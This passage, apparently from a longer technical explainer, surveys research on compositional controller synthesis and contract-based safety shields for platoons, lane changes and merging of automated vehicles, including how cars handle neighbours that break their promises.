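When Damm and Finkbeiner compute each car's strategy separately, the time to compute the strategies grows only linearly with the number of cars, but combining them and checking the result takes exponential time. Computing the strategies in sequence makes each step harder than the last, because the specification for the next car has to include the earlier cars' assumptions.

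The trees also get wider. With three actions per car, a group of three gives the other cars nine joint actions at each step, and a group of ten gives them 19,683. The three-car example avoids most of this growth because the ego vehicle's tree can leave out the car ahead. If every car needed the plans of only one or two neighbours, the trees might stay manageable on a long road. But in dense traffic, a neighbour's plan can depend on the car ahead of it, whose plan depends on the next, and there is no proof that such chains stay short.

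Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, reduce the computation by first computing a controller from the formula alone, without a model of the other component. They attach a condition, called a prophecy, to each possible action. In the two-car example, the prophecy for accelerating would be that the neighbour will not accelerate in the same step. Once a model of the other component is available, the program checks which prophecies hold and derives a specific controller. In experiments, this scaled better than standard synthesis when the model of the other component was large. The method covers only safety requirements, but adding a deadline such as the next exit turns "eventually get away" into a safety requirement.

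### A shield for each car in a platoon

A car can guarantee in advance that it will never do certain things, instead of revealing its plan. Such guarantees, called contracts, also connect the parts of a road network and the controllers inside a car that changes lanes. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses contracts to compute shields, which are filters that block every action that could lead to a violation and let another program choose among the rest.

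The platoon's cars are numbered from back to front. Once a second, each car changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 m/s, staying between −10 and 20 m/s. The front car chooses its changes at random, and the controllers must handle anything it does. All gaps must stay between 0 and 200 m. If two cars collide, they stop permanently.

A car with another one behind it cannot have its own shield that watches only the gap ahead and the speeds of the car and the one in front. The car behind might crash into it and bring it to a standstill, and the car ahead could then reverse into it. Measuring the gap behind as well would not help, because the car cannot control the one following it.

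Brorholt and colleagues design each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The rear car's shield doesn't need this assumption because there is no car behind, and it guarantees that the rear car never hits the car ahead. That car's shield can rely on this guarantee and provides the same one to the next car ahead. Each guarantee depends only on cars further back, so the argument isn't circular. All the cars can use copies of the same shield, and they don't have to communicate while driving.

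| Shield | Cars in the platoon | Largest gap allowed | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole platoon | 3 | 200 m | less than 3% complete after 12 hours |
| One for the whole platoon | 3 | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| One per car | 3 | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| One per car | 10 | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

Splitting the problem made synthesis about 1,500 times as fast for three cars and the smaller range. With speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in steps of 1 m, a shield for one pair of cars has to cover about 51,000 states. A joint shield for three cars would have to cover about 160 million, and one for ten about $6 \times 10^{32}$. Synthesising the separate shields takes the same time for a platoon of any length, because the same computation is used for every car.

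The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to train the nine controlled cars to keep the gaps small for 100 seconds. Cars trained one after another with shields had an average gap of about 29 m, compared with about 80 m for shielded cars that acted at random. The shielded cars never violated the safety requirement in the evaluation. A standard learning method without shields scored better on the training objective, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing.

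A joint shield can permit actions that separate shields must block because they are safe only if another car does something specific at the same time. Using separate shields loses little in the platoon, since each car mainly has to react to the one ahead. The researchers also had to write the guarantees by hand, and they call finding them "an art". Their second case study was a chemical plant with ten storage units. Only two units had to avoid running empty, but those two could have shields only once the same guarantee was added for the others.

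*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automates shield synthesis for systems with continuous motion and compresses the result so that it fits on a small on-board computer.

### Promises that depend on each other

Few lane changes have an order like the platoon's. A car that wants to enter a gap relies on the helper to keep it open, while the helper relies on the entering car not to move over too early. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows promises that depend on each other in this way.

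In their smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. Choosing 1 is like entering a gap with room for one car. If each agent's shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, neither agent may ever choose 1, and the gap stays empty. The same thing happened to the motorway lane controllers that could act simultaneously without claims. If the second agent is guaranteed to always choose 0, the first agent's shield can allow 1.

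The method checks all the promises at once so that two promises can't justify each other without any real basis. It combines the model of the environment with an automaton for each promise and removes unsafe states until nothing changes, as in the five-cell game. It then derives a separate filter for each agent. Agents choose from a library of promises that have passed this check, and learn which set gives the best results. Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. The agents run without central control, but the check beforehand covers all of them together, so the method loses part of what made the platoon's shields so easy to compute.

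*Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026) notes that methods designed for traffic often assume cooperation or central coordination, or don't focus on formal safety guarantees. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that finding a slot for every merging car becomes a combinatorial problem as the number of cars grows. It uses control barrier functions, which limit each car's control inputs to keep the car within a safe region, and doesn't fix an order in advance.

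### When a neighbour breaks its promise

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) explicitly defines a contract so that it requires nothing more once its assumption fails. The harm a broken promise does depends on what the car used it for. In the two-car example, if the neighbour announces that it will brake but accelerates instead, the ego vehicle also accelerates, stays beside it and loses some time. It does not crash as long as it checks the gap before moving over. In the example with one gap, the first agent enters because the second has promised to stay out, so the result is unsafe at once if the second enters as well. In the platoon, a car that has been hit from behind has a shield that was computed on the assumption that this never happens. The front car must also stay within the model, which it fails to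 do if it brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 2.

A promise can also be deliberately false. Damm and colleagues warn that their analysis shows an attacker where to cause chaos by pretending to pass on information and then not acting on it. A false promise can do more damage when a group of cars has more to gain from a true one.

A car can respond to a neighbour's broken promise only if it can detect the breach. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) checks each step against the assumptions, using the robot's inputs before the step, its action, and its inputs afterwards. A car could detect this way that a neighbour has not braked as announced. If it counts the steps, it could also detect a broken promise to change speed within three steps. But it can never detect a broken promise to change speed "eventually". *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models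 to help repair a robot's controller after a violation.

Cars could also negotiate a new promise. Reinecke and Schupp (2026), in *Let's Talk This Out*, propose a procedure for components that know only their own models and their direct neighbours. A component that can't reach its target identifies the assumption responsible and computes the full range of values that would solve the problem. It sends this range to the neighbour that controls the value, which replies with a new value or a refusal. Suppose a car needs the gap beside it to grow by 30 m in 10 seconds, but the helper is driving only 1 m/s slower. The car would ask the helper to drive at least 3 m/s slower, and the helper could choose any speed in that range.

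The demonstration of the procedure used a small energy grid with a wind turbine, a controller and a household in a chain. When the wind dropped from its normal strength to 6 units, the controller could lower the turbine's target by itself. At 3 units it had to request that the household use less power, and at 1 unit the household rejected the request because no solution existed. More complex networks, in which requests might travel in a circle, are left for future work. Messages also take time. A car at 25 m/s covers 5 m during every 0.2 seconds of negotiation, so it needs enough free road to stop safely if its request is rejected.
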